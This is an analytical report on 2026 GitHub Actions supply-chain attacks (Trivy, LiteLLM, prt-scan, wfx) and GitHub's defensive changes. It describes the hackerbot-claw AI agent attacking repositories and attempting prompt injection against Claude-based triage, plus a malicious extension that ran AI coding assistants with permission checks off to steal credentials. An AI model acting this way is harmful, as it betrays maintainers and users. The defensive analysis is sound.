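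More than 10,000 public workflows used Claude's GitHub action when Datadog's engineers wrote their report. The engineers recommend giving the model only the tools it needs and keeping secrets out of the step where it runs. They also treat its answer as untrusted text. In their example, the model sorts pull requests into three categories, and the next step stops if the answer is anything else.

### How much the bot did by itself

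The account claimed in its profile to be an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and to use a catalogue of 47 vulnerability patterns to scan repositories, verify what it found and carry out demonstrations. Boost Security Labs' *MegaGame10418* identifies the software as OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can run.

Cohen looked for evidence in the timing of the attacks and in the account's public records. Only 11 seconds passed between one fork and the first change to it, and some probes lasted less than a minute. The attacker also adapted quickly, with 11 minutes between the last two attempts on awesome-go. The timing supports automation, although an ordinary script could have pushed a prepared change just as fast.

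Other signs suggest that a person was closely involved. Somebody manually started 10 of the 69 recorded runs of the workflow that updated the account's profile, in four sessions that fell into two regular periods of the day. About half an hour after the theft from Trivy, the profile began to update every five hours instead of every 30 minutes, perhaps to attract less attention. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and made the main decisions, while a language model wrote the attacks and handled the repeated attempts.

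That reading is reasonable, but some of the evidence fits either view. A language model can reword a failed prompt within 12 minutes as easily as a person can, and an agent could have changed its own schedule. The manual runs are the strongest sign of a person, but they show only that somebody maintained the account's profile. Settling the question would require the agent's own logs or the operator's instructions.

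The unsafe workflows were public and followed known patterns, so automated tools could find them. Boost Security Labs' scanner found the flaw in Trivy's workflow on November 29, 2025, three months before the first known attack on it.

### Two thefts from Trivy

hackerbot-claw wasn't the first to exploit Trivy's workflow. At 00:18 UTC on February 27, an account called MegaGame10418 opened a pull request, added a hostile version of the set-up action within a minute and closed the pull request 17 seconds later. The job kept running. The attacker's script searched the runner's memory for secrets and sent them to a web address, which received its last message at 00:27. Boost Security Labs thinks that this is probably when the personal access token arrived.

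hackerbot-claw used the same workflow about 27 hours later. Nineteen minutes after its code ran, it pushed a boastful message directly to Trivy's main branch with a stolen token. The token worked across Aqua Security, the company that develops Trivy, and not only in the repository where the workflow ran. With it, the attacker made the repository private, renamed it and deleted 97 releases. The attacker could also reach the keys for publishing Trivy's extension to the code editor VS Code, and uploaded a malicious version to the Open VSX marketplace. According to Cohen, the extension started any of five AI coding assistants it found on a developer's computer, with their permission checks turned off, and told them to collect credentials.

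Sources disagree on whether the two accounts belonged to one attacker. A Trivy maintainer quoted by Boost Security Labs initially thought they did, based on Aqua's audit logs. The security site ramimac.me rejects the common claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. Citing Aqua's later post-mortem, it attributes the token theft to MegaGame10418 and describes hackerbot-claw's behaviour as different from the main attacker's. The post-mortem should carry more weight than a first impression from the logs. hackerbot-claw clearly had a working token of its own, but the later damage may have come from the earlier, much quieter theft.

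### From one token to other projects' pipelines

Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and began to replace its credentials, but didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the public record of the attack, the replacement took several days, and an attacker who still held a valid token could have used it to steal new secrets as Aqua created them. In their attack on PyTorch, Khan and Stawinski had similarly used a token with write access to obtain secrets from another workflow. Aqua's timeline, as relayed by TechNadu, likewise attributes the attacker's continued access to credentials that were still valid.

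On March 19, the attacker used the aqua-bot account to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4 (Boost Security Labs). The attacker also altered trivy-action and setup-trivy, two prepackaged actions that other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows. Around the same time, somebody deleted the discussion in which Aqua had disclosed the February incident, StepSecurity reports.

The actions gave the attacker a way into other projects because a GitHub workflow can specify an action's version by a tag, such as "v1", which can be moved to a different commit. A workflow can also specify the identifier of one exact commit. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all 7 of setup-trivy's to commits containing a program that stole credentials. Any workflow that used one of those tags then ran the program the next time it scanned for flaws, even though nobody had changed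 that project's repository.

A GitHub feature that prevents changes to a published release protected 0.35.0, the one trivy-action tag that survived. Aqua had turned the feature on two weeks earlier. Projects that named an exact commit were mostly safe as well, but versions of trivy-action from before April 9, 2025 called setup-trivy by its tag. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634*, a project that had fixed one of these older versions by its commit would have run a safe trivy-action that then fetched a malicious setup-trivy.

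Aqua said it was working with Sygnia, an incident response company, on a full review of its credentials and access controls (Aqua Security (2026)). According to OSV, anyone who may have run an affected version should treat every secret in that pipeline as stolen.

### LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. On March 24, five days after the malicious Trivy release, somebody uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI with code that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. LiteLLM's leaders attribute the attack to Trivy in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The project's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it received a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment that held the permanent keys for publishing releases, so the scanner could read those keys even though it didn't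 need them.

An unsafe GitHub workflow at one company exposed LiteLLM's releases, even though LiteLLM ran its tests on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. Users of the official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

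The link to Trivy is well documented but not certain. Dholakia and Jaff call it their current understanding and had asked Google's Mandiant security team to confirm the source. PyPI states the link as fact and attributes malicious releases of telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, to the same exposure.

LiteLLM's developers wrote that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI put the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's download figures support the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every user had received the newest version. PyPI now advises developers to set their installation tools to ignore packages less than a few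 days old, which would have kept out both malicious versions.

No such link has been documented for PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises the training of PyTorch models. Its developers at Lightning AI announced on April 30 that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code for stealing credentials. They were still investigating the cause when they updated their advisory on May 12, and the updated version, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), doesn't mention Trivy.

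Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* reports that the project's normal workflow publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but the attacker published only "lightning" and used a different version of Python. This suggests that somebody used valid publishing credentials outside the normal workflow. The credentials may have been stolen by the compromised Trivy or from a maintainer's laptop, but the similar malware and the closeness in time aren't enough to tell which.

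LiteLLM suffered a second compromise on October 21, 2026, with a different documented cause. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to May 27, when a developer accidentally put the master key for an internal system of AI agents into a public repository. The team quickly removed the file and noted that the key needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The attacker then added workflows to branches of private repositories to collect more secrets, including tokens from two engineers.

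After March, LiteLLM's developers separated their release process from their tests and replaced the permanent PyPI key with trusted publishing. Neither change helped in October, because the attacker made the official pipeline build, sign and publish the malicious version. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker held two engineers' tokens. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway, though somebody would have been more likely to notice.

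## Mass attacks on public workflows in 2026

The attacker behind hackerbot-claw chose seven repositories and worked on some of them for hours. On March 11, 2026, nine days after that campaign ended, another attacker began sending almost identical pull requests to hundreds of projects. This campaign relied on pwn requests, and researchers call it prt-scan after the names of its branches. In September, somebody tried script injection on 61 repositories. The two later campaigns give some idea of how often such attacks work against projects that the attackers did not carefully select, but the answer depends heavily on what one counts.

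### Six waves of pull requests

The security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified prt-scan on April 2. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces it to three weeks earlier, through six GitHub accounts that used the same pull request title and branch names.

| Dates in 2026 | Pull requests | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 11–13 | 10 | The attacker tried several ways to run code in small repositories |
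| March 13–16 | 47 | Larger projects became targets |
| March 28 | 11 in 37 minutes | The attacker refined the method |
| March 28–29 | No count given | Each pull request added the same long shell script |
| April 2 | 13 | The attacker chose well-known projects and began to fit the files to each one |
| April 2–3 | More than 475 in 26 hours | The code matched each project's programming language |

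The five known counts add up to at least 556. In the last wave, the attacker opened a pull request every three or four minutes.

The attacker searched for repositories that used pull_request_target, forked them, and added code to a file that a build or test would run automatically. If a workflow fetched and ran that file, the code copied the job's credentials and looked up the names of the repository's other secrets. A background program then checked for ten minutes for any more that later steps loaded. Five of its 22 search terms named AI companies or models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose keys let the holder run models at somebody else's expense.

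SafeDep's *prt-scan*, an analysis by another security company, follows one attack on obsidian-switcher-plus, an extension for the note-taking program Obsidian. The project's pull_request_target workflow fetched the attacker's version of the extension, installed the dependencies, and built and tested it. The attacker had inserted code to steal credentials before each of the project's own commands, so the real tests still ran and passed. The job had access to a personal access token as well as its GITHUB_TOKEN. A community member noticed the odd pull request and the maintainer closed it, but the attacker's code had already run.

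The attacker wrote the stolen data to the job's log or to comments on the pull request, and never sent it to their own server. A tool that blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses would therefore not have detected the theft. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found the log could also have read the credentials.

Wiz confirmed that the attacker stole AWS keys and tokens for Cloudflare and Netlify, two companies that host websites. The attacker also published malicious code in 106 versions of two packages, both run by the same maintainer, on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. Most of the successful attacks were less serious, hitting small hobby projects and exposing only GitHub credentials that soon expired. In one case the background program captured an AWS secret key but missed the key ID that AWS requires with it.

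Wiz thinks the attacker used AI because the attack was fast and the code was adapted to each project and followed its conventions well. The speed is weak evidence, since an ordinary script can open 18 pull requests an hour. The adaptation is better evidence, because between late March and early April the attacker went from adding the same script to every project to writing Go tests for Go projects and pytest files for Python ones. Some of the mistakes also look like a language model's, including a file called pip.py that served no obvious purpose. But unlike hackerbot-claw, this attacker never claimed to be an AI agent, and nobody has published records from the attacker's side.

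### Why most attempts failed

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. It gives much of the credit to the projects' settings. Sentry, OpenSearch, NixOS, Jina AI and other prominent targets blocked the attack by requiring approval for first-time contributors, restricting who could start a workflow, or starting it only when certain files changed.

GitHub's approval gate doesn't cover pull_request_target, the trigger the attacker was looking for. The gate could have held back only ordinary tests, which would have given the attacker little. Wiz's conclusion that contributor approval protects prominent repositories is therefore too reassuring, unless it refers to checks that maintainers wrote into the workflows themselves.

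The attacker also made many mistakes. Some pull requests put a Rust build file into a Python project, where nothing would run it. Another part of the code tried to add a workflow that would reveal the value of every secret in the repository. SafeDep calls this the critical step, while Wiz expected it to fail because the stolen token usually lacked write access. Even write access wouldn't have been enough, because GitHub doesn't let a GITHUB_TOKEN change workflow files, a restriction Khan and Stawinski had to work around at PyTorch.

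Some projects run privileged tests on a pull request only after a maintainer adds a label such as "safe to test", and prt-scan's code tried to add the label itself. Wiz calls this circular because the attacker would already need a token with write access, but SafeDep concludes that labels are not a sufficient defence. SafeDep's concern is valid if a project has two workflows, because an insecure one could supply the token needed to add the label that the better-protected one requires. However, GitHub doesn't start workflows for most events caused with a GITHUB_TOKEN, so the label would have had no effect until something else started the second workflow. Neither company reports a case in which the trick worked.

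One of the failed steps was a request to cloud providers' metadata services for the machine's own credentials. Wiz is probably wrong that this is "doomed to fail" on self-hosted runners, because a GPU machine that a project rents from one of those providers may well be able to reach such a service. Wiz's claim may be true of GitHub's machines, which hold no cloud credentials belonging to the project. The background program would also be more dangerous on a rented machine if the runner is non-ephemeral, because the next job could start within ten minutes.

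SafeDep found that the automated reviewers CodeRabbit, Sourcery AI and Qodo flagged the malicious code, while Codacy reported no issues and a fifth bot approved the pull request. Even a correct warning usually comes too late to stop the code from running, as happened at Datadog.

### Machine learning projects among the targets

SafeDep's sample of targets includes sagemaker-core, a Python library for Amazon's machine learning service SageMaker, and Fundus, the flairNLP group's tool for extracting language data. In sagemaker-core, the attacker added a file that pytest loads before any test. SafeDep thought the project's tests probably had AWS credentials, which would have made the project one of the most valuable targets on the list. SafeDep did not find that the code had run, and it lists the pull request only as still open.

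Wiz reports that Jina AI, which develops search models, blocked the attack. One of the March targets was a personal account's repository called langextract, which is also the name of a Google library that uses language models to extract information from text. Neither company names PyTorch, TensorFlow or another large framework as a target. The attacker seems to have targeted whatever repositories the search for pull_request_target returned, and machine learning projects were a small part of those.

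### Commands hidden in issues

Babo and Nakibly of the security company Radware reported on October 29, 2026 that they had found a coordinated series of issues, pull requests and comments containing shell commands hidden in HTML. The attacker didn't need to fork any repositories for this campaign, which took place in September. Radware counted 83 posts aimed at 61 repositories, according to rulestack, a developer account that wrote a short program to check for the same weakness.

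GitHub issues can contain some HTML, and parts of it, such as HTML comments, don't appear on the page. A maintainer might therefore see an ordinary bug report. GitHub still stores the hidden text, so a workflow that reads the issue's text receives the hidden part too.

In most repositories, these hidden commands do no harm. A workflow that only adds the label "needs triage" to new issues, for example, never uses their text. As with hackerbot-claw's branch names, a hidden command runs only if the workflow pastes the text into one of its own shell commands. The HTML keeps people from noticing the command but makes no difference to the shell.

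Hidden text can also influence an AI agent that reads issues, as hackerbot-claw's operator had hoped it would at Datadog, but the text must then contain instructions the model will follow rather than a shell command.

The damage can be severe where the weakness exists. According to Trend Micro, the malicious elementary-data package released in April carried the signature of the project's genuine pipeline, so a user who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Radware found evidence that commands also ran in the September campaign and that the attacker tried to send out data from the test systems. An attacker can run commands without finding useful credentials, so execution alone doesn't show that the attacker gained anything.

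### What the success rates measure

| Campaign | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw | Code ran in 5 or 6 repositories | 7 repositories | 71% or 86% |
| prt-scan (Wiz) | Fewer than a tenth of attempts | More than 450 analysed attempts | Under 10% |
| prt-scan (SafeDep) | 1 confirmed compromise | 4 cases examined in detail | 25% |
| prt-scan (SafeDep) | The same compromise | 256 pull requests | 0.4% |

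SafeDep's 25% and 0.4% success rates are based on the same single success, counted first out of four pull requests and then out of all 256. The 25% is too high as an estimate for the campaign, because SafeDep picked the four that looked most dangerous. The 0.4% is probably too low, because it counts the other 252 as failures although SafeDep didn't examine them as closely. SafeDep also notes that none of the 256 were merged, but a pwn request can succeed without a merge.

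The success rate of the September campaign also depends on whether it is measured by repository or by post. If a single post caused a command to run in one repository, the rate would be 1.6% of the 61 repositories or 1.2% of the 83 posts. For two repositories, with one successful post each, it would be 3.3% or 2.4%. Counting repositories is better for judging how common the weakness is, because several posts to the same project test the same workflows.

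A low success rate doesn't by itself show that projects are well protected. Suppose prt-scan had reached 450 repositories and run code in 45 of them, a rate of 10%. Perhaps only 45 had an unsafe workflow, and the attack worked on all of them. Or perhaps 90 had one, and the attack failed on half of them because of the attacker's mistakes. In the second case, a more competent attacker could double the number of victims without finding new targets. Wiz's account is closer to the second case, because many of prt-scan's files could never have run.

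Much of the difference from hackerbot-claw, which ran code in more than half of its targets, comes from how the operators chose targets, as Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) also notes. hackerbot-claw's operator looked for workflows with a known flaw before attacking, while prt-scan's operator searched for a trigger that many projects use safely. prt-scan's approach was inefficient, but failed attempts took almost no effort. Wiz estimates that its roughly 500 attempts produced dozens of compromises, several times as many as hackerbot-claw's.

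Researchers may also miss successful attacks, because a public job log doesn't show what an attacker later does with a stolen token. In the obsidian-switcher-plus case, SafeDep found no comment from the background program. Either the token lacked permission to post one, or the attacker had already taken the data from the log.

### Stolen accounts in November

A much larger campaign began on November 10, and safe pull request workflows did not protect against it. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attacker had valid tokens for real developers' and bots' accounts. In each repository a token could write to, the attacker first opened a harmless-looking pull request, probably to test the access. Where the permissions allowed, the attacker then pushed a program called wfx directly to the default branch, and GitHub Actions ran it like any other change by a trusted developer. wfx collected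 the repository's secrets and any cloud credentials, and it tried to keep access to AWS and Azure accounts after the owners replaced their keys. The attacker usually reverted the change and deleted the record of the run within a minute, which left a gap in the project's run numbers.

The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that wfx ran in at least 1,806 repositories. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, citing the security company Aikido, says that 61,764 repositories received pull requests, or about 13 for each stolen account. StepSecurity stresses that these pull requests were only probes, and that the attacker pushed wfx itself to thousands of repositories, not tens of thousands. Headlines such as Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*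 don't make this distinction. The success rate of wfx was therefore higher than the 2.9% found by dividing 1,806 by 61,764. If the attacker pushed wfx to 3,000 repositories, it ran in at least 60% of them, and if to 6,000, in at least 30%.

It is unclear where the tokens came from. GitHub had issued some of them to the app of Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, so that the app could act for developers who had authorized it. StepSecurity linked 173 of the probes to that app but found no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io. Most of the activity used other credentials, including personal access tokens. A pwn request can yield such credentials, so those stolen from unsafe workflows may be used in later campaigns of this sort, although nobody has shown that they were used in this one.

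A project could lose its secrets to wfx even if it had removed pull_request_target, required approval for every outsider and quoted every variable correctly, because the attacker used a stolen account with write access. The useful defences limited what people with write access could do. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the default branch normally prevented a single stolen account from pushing wfx there. A project could also keep its publishing keys in a deployment environment that required a reviewer's approval, so that wfx could run without receiving them.

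## GitHub's changes to triggers, tokens and defaults

The wfx attacker used stolen accounts, but the pwn requests earlier in 2026 depended on GitHub's own rules. These rules determine which events let a stranger start a job with access to secrets, and what the job's token can do by default. GitHub left most of them unchanged for years, then changed several between December 2025 and December 2026. The new rules block the most common pwn requests but do much less to protect a self-hosted runner that takes one job after another.

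### The defaults from 2018 to 2023

GitHub launched Actions in 2018 and made it free for public repositories the following year. According to Houwing, GitHub often put convenience ahead of security at first. Most jobs got a GITHUB_TOKEN with permission to change almost anything in the repository. If a project required an approval before merging a pull request, a workflow could approve it.

Jobs from fork pull requests were an exception. In 2020, GitHub added pull_request_target so that maintainers could automatically label and comment on those pull requests.

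In 2021, GitHub introduced the permissions key, which lets maintainers list in a workflow file what a job's token may do, such as read the code and comment on pull requests. The token can then do nothing else. Without a list, the token gets the repository's default permissions. GitHub's security researchers described the pwn request the same year.

In 2022, GitHub let owners stop workflows from approving pull requests, but it left approval on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In February 2023, it made the default token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories. Owners of older ones had to choose the read-only setting themselves.

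The old default still left a project exposed three years later. In the April 2026 attack on elementary-data, the vulnerable workflow had no permissions list, so the attacker's command ran with a token that had write access. According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), the attacker used the token to publish a malicious package within ten minutes, without any action by a maintainer.

### Old workflow files on other branches

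Until December 8, 2025, a pull_request_target job used the workflow file from the branch the pull request targeted. An outsider opening a pull request could therefore choose a branch with an old, unsafe version of the file. sisaku-security's *GHSL-2025-111* describes this problem in Nx, a build tool. The developers had fixed a flawed workflow on the default branch, but unsafe copies remained on two other branches.

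GitHub now always takes the workflow file for `pull_request_target` from the default branch, as its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains. The change applied to every repository automatically and broke some legitimate workflows. For example, kumvijaya, a contributor to the router operating system VyOS, had to rewrite workflows that were meant to run for particular branches.

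The change covers only this trigger, so it is still worth deleting old copies of other workflows, as TensorFlow did.

On the same day, GitHub changed how it decides whether a pull request's job may use a deployment environment that is open only to certain branches. It now checks the reference that the job runs on, instead of the name of the pull request's own branch, which an outsider can choose. For an ordinary pull_request job, that reference is the trial merge, so an outsider can no longer gain access by copying a release branch's name. Projects whose tests legitimately used an environment had to update their rules.

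For pull_request_target jobs, GitHub checks an environment's branch rule against the default branch, so an environment open only to that branch accepts them. If a maintainer's job uses such an environment and also runs a fork's code, the branch rule won't protect the environment's secrets, though a required reviewer might.

### Checkout and the shared cache

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of the checkout action, which blocks the step most pwn requests rely on. In a pull_request_target job, the action does not fetch a fork's code if the workflow names the fork's repository or the pull request's latest or merge commit. It applies the same check in a workflow_run job if a pull request started the earlier workflow. The checkout fails before the job can run anything from the fork.

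Projects that need to fetch a fork's code in such a job can opt out with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting. GitHub chose the name so that reviewers would notice it.

A workflow can still be unsafe if it fetches the same code with a git command or starts on issue_comment. The new check would not have stopped the attack on Akri, which began with a comment.

GitHub also added the check to older supported versions of the action, after postponing the original date of July 16. According to TechRepublic, workflows that named a version loosely, such as "v4", had received it automatically by the end of July. Projects whose workflows named an exact commit, which is otherwise safer, had to update the action themselves.

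A week after releasing version 7, GitHub restricted the shared build cache, which attackers could use to get from an unimportant job to a release. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) says that jobs started by triggers such as pull_request_target and issue_comment can still read the default branch's cache but can no longer write to it. An ordinary pull_request job can still save files to its own separate cache.

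This rule is on by default. If an affected workflow tries to save files to the cache, GitHub logs a warning and continues the job without saving them, so later runs may be slower. Maintainers can fix this by saving the files from a job triggered by pushes to the default branch. They can also restore write access with the cache-mode setting, but GitHub warns that this brings back the risk of cache poisoning.

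The rule doesn't cover files on a self-hosted runner's disk or a separate store such as PyTorch's compiler cache. An intruder on a reused runner could also wait for a push to start a job, because those jobs can still write to GitHub's cache.

### Who and what may start a workflow

Anyone with write access to a repository can normally start its workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) previewed workflow execution protections, which let administrators specify which people, roles and apps may start workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub checks these rules before a run begins, so an attacker can't bypass them by editing the workflow file.

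An organisation could, for example, let only maintainers start workflows on request. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reports that the general release on September 17 added rules for individual workflow files. A project can now restrict its release workflow without affecting its tests, but it has to set up these restrictions itself.

GitHub made blocking pull_request_target the default for public repositories that have no event policy of their own. It postponed enforcement from November 2 to December 2 and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on November 9 and 16, when affected workflows would fail with an error message. Owners could check beforehand which runs the rule would stop.

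This rule is broader than the check in the checkout action because it stops the whole job. It therefore also prevents script injection through a branch name, and pwn requests that fetch code with a git command. But it also stops harmless workflows, such as those that only label pull requests. Owners who depend on such workflows must explicitly allow the trigger, either generally or for particular files.

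GitHub doesn't inspect what a workflow does before an owner allows it, so a maintainer who allows the trigger everywhere to get automatic labels back may also allow an unsafe workflow. The rule also doesn't cover issue_comment or workflow_run.

GitHub's automatic hold on suspicious runs, introduced in July, requires no setup. Whoever approves a held run must do so in a logged-in web session, so an attacker with only a stolen token can't approve their own run.

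### Secrets, dependencies and network access

In March 2026, GitHub (2026) published a security roadmap with a target of about six months for releasing execution protections and lockfiles. GitHub released the protections on time and the lockfiles about a month late.

A lockfile records the exact commit of every prepackaged action that a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions. The workflow then runs those commits even if someone moves a version tag. A lockfile created before the March 2026 attack would have protected projects from the altered tags of trivy-action and setup-trivy.

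GitHub lets projects adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time, and administrators can require them (GitHub, 2026). Once a workflow has a lockfile, every action it uses must be in the file, so maintainers have to update it whenever they add an action. GitHub (2026) also warns that locking an action doesn't show whether it is safe. A project that locks a malicious version will keep running it.

The roadmap also includes scoped secrets, which GitHub would release only to a chosen branch, environment or workflow. They would address the problem at PyTorch, where the "weekly" workflow received its tokens even on the researchers' altered branch. GitHub aimed to preview scoped secrets by late September but doesn't mention them in its list of Actions updates from April to September. It also plans to stop giving everyone with write access the right to manage secrets.

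GitHub also plans a firewall that limits where GitHub-hosted runners can send data. It would work outside the virtual machine, so a program with administrator rights inside couldn't turn it off. GitHub planned a preview between late September and late December. The firewall would make it harder to send a stolen token to an attacker's server, but prt-scan's attacker wrote stolen data to GitHub's own logs and comments. The firewall also wouldn't cover self-hosted runners.

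GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall in October. It checks the software that runners download and can reject packages that are very new or contain known malware. Only Enterprise Cloud customers can use it, and they have to configure their machines to send requests through it. It wouldn't stop hostile code that arrives in the pull request.

### The PyTorch attack under the new rules

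The table follows Khan and Stawinski's attack through a hypothetical project with PyTorch's 2023 settings and none of the optional protections turned on.

| Step | Result now | New protection that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Become a contributor with a typo fix | Continues | None |
| Send a job to a self-hosted runner with an edited pull_request workflow | Probably continues | GitHub may hold the run as suspicious |
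| Leave a program on the machine | Continues | None |
| Copy a write token from a later job | Continues | The read-only default, but only in repositories created since February 2023 |
| Start "weekly" on an altered branch | Continues | An optional limit on who may start workflows |
| Take the two bots' tokens | Continues | Scoped secrets, once GitHub releases them |

The attack would probably still work because the researchers got in through the `pull_request` trigger, which the new default rules don't affect, and took credentials from other jobs.

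Under the optional limit on starting workflows, a rule that allowed only named maintainers to start "weekly" should have refused the stolen token, because a GITHUB_TOKEN acts as GitHub's automation account and not as a maintainer. The researchers would still have controlled the machine and been able to alter the release page.

### The Trivy attack under the new rules

GitHub's changes would now stop the February 2026 pwn request against Trivy much earlier. Trivy's workflow used pull_request_target in a public repository, so the default block would prevent it from starting. Even if the maintainers had allowed the trigger, the new checkout action would not fetch the fork's code.

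That second barrier depends on the version of the action. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) includes a simplified copy of Trivy's workflow in which the checkout action is pinned to an exact commit. A real workflow written that way would not have received the new check automatically.

If the hostile code did run, GitHub's other new defaults wouldn't stop it from stealing the personal access token. Lockfiles would have limited the later spread through trivy-action, but they wouldn't have helped LiteLLM, which used CircleCI and installed Trivy without specifying a version.

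The attack on elementary-data might still succeed today. It used script injection through a comment, so neither the block on pull_request_target nor the checkout action would apply. An older repository may still give the job a write token. The main remaining default protection would be the hold on suspicious runs, which may not catch the attack.

### Who is responsible

Trivy's developers blamed a "misconfiguration" for the breach. *GitHub Actions is a trap* disputes this, because the workflow didn't mention any secrets, pinned its third-party actions to exact commits and looked safe at first glance. The security company Socket similarly says that maintainers have repeatedly failed to realise that a workflow file can come from a trusted branch while the code it runs comes from a fork.

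Other critics focus on the defaults. In *Third-Party GitHub Actions*, Avital criticises giving jobs broad permissions unless maintainers opt out, and finds that even very popular projects manage these permissions badly. In *Dangerous by default*, Chierici (2025) reports that researchers at the security company Sysdig gained access to dozens of open-source projects through insecure workflows.

GitHub has tended to describe the problem as one it shares with its users. In November 2025, it attributed the flaws to the flexibility of pull_request_target combined with users' lack of understanding of the risks. It advises maintainers of public repositories to choose workflow triggers and runners carefully, because anyone on the internet can propose changes. GitHub Security Lab, its research team, recommends testing outsiders' code in one workflow and using credentials in another.

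GitHub is right that it warned people about the dangerous pattern in Trivy's workflow, which it described in a 2021 blog post. The pull_request_target trigger doesn't run a fork's code unless a maintainer changes what the job fetches or executes. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* argues that the affected maintainers did nothing unusual and that their workflows resembled GitHub's own examples. This is a fair description of the missing permissions list, but not of the unsafe checkout, which GitHub's current guide labels insecure.

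The warnings clearly weren't enough, though. Trivy's developers make security software, and they still missed the flaw. In 2023, GitHub connected reused machines to a public repository against its own advice. By April 2025, GitHub's workflow scanner had found more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 158,000 repositories (GitHub, 2025). Many may have been harmless, but the number should have made it hard to believe that better documentation would solve the problem.

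GitHub has largely accepted this, writing in its roadmap that "too many of these vulnerabilities are easy to introduce and hard to detect". InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that many of the changes between March and July altered defaults instead of adding options. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the new tools. Lockfiles and limits on who may start workflows do depend on such adoption, but the cache rule protects users even if they don't know about it.

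GitHub had reason to be cautious about breaking workflows, as the VyOS rewrite and the postponed deadlines show. But it did not say in its announcements how many workflows broke, so the extent of the disruption is hard to judge. Avoiding disruption is a better reason to make changes gradually than to wait the five years that passed between GitHub's warning about pwn requests and the new checkout action. In 2026, GitHub reduced the disruption with advance warnings, trial blocks and ways to opt out, which it could have tried sooner.

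Project owners are still responsible for some of the damage. Aqua used a personal access token that worked across the company and left some old credentials valid after the first theft, neither of which GitHub's defaults required.

GitHub's written advice on self-hosted runners is much stricter than its defaults. GitHub repeats its warning about strangers' pull requests in *Enforcing policies for GitHub Actions in your enterprise*, a guide for administrators, but by default anyone with administrator access to a repository can add a self-hosted runner. GitHub already enforces version requirements for the runner program, so it can impose conditions on machines it doesn't own. It could also make owners confirm that they accept the risk before they connect a non-ephemeral runner to a public repository, much as it does for unsafe checkouts. Requiring this only for new connections wouldn't break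 any existing workflow.

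## How many public workflows are exploitable

By April 2025, GitHub's workflow scanner had reported more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities. The security company Kaspersky examined about 30,000 popular repositories and found critical flaws in eight (*Potential Threat*, 2026). These figures are compatible because a potential vulnerability may be no more than a missing precaution. Other researchers have counted workflows that run an outsider's code or paste an outsider's text into a command. Workflows that would let an outsider take a useful credential are much harder to count, because that risk depends partly on settings and machines that outsiders can't inspect.

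### The first large studies

Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo (2022), in *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows*, built a scanner called GHAST and ran it on 50 projects drawn at random from the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub. They also scanned the repositories those projects depended on, for a total of 646. GHAST reported 24,905 issues, and all but 20 were misconfigurations, such as an outdated action or a missing permissions list.

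The researchers confirmed the remaining 20 by running the affected workflows on their own runner. Ten were jobs that handled secrets carelessly and might reveal them, for example in a log. Nine were script injections, only two of which an outsider could exploit without a maintainer's help. The 20 flaws affected at most 3.1% of the repositories.

The same year, Koishybayev and colleagues presented a study of about 447,000 workflows at the USENIX Security conference. They found that 99.8% had more access than necessary, and they classed 23.7% as open to attack through a pull request. A workflow counted as open to attack if a pull request could start it and it used code from the repository. Most ordinary tests meet both conditions, so *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026) overstates the risk when it describes this group as vulnerable to malicious pull requests.

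Such a test does little harm on a GitHub-hosted runner but can be dangerous on a non-ephemeral self-hosted one, so the 23.7% includes both fairly harmless tests and some of the most dangerous ones. The 99.8% is out of date because it predates the read-only default for new repositories.

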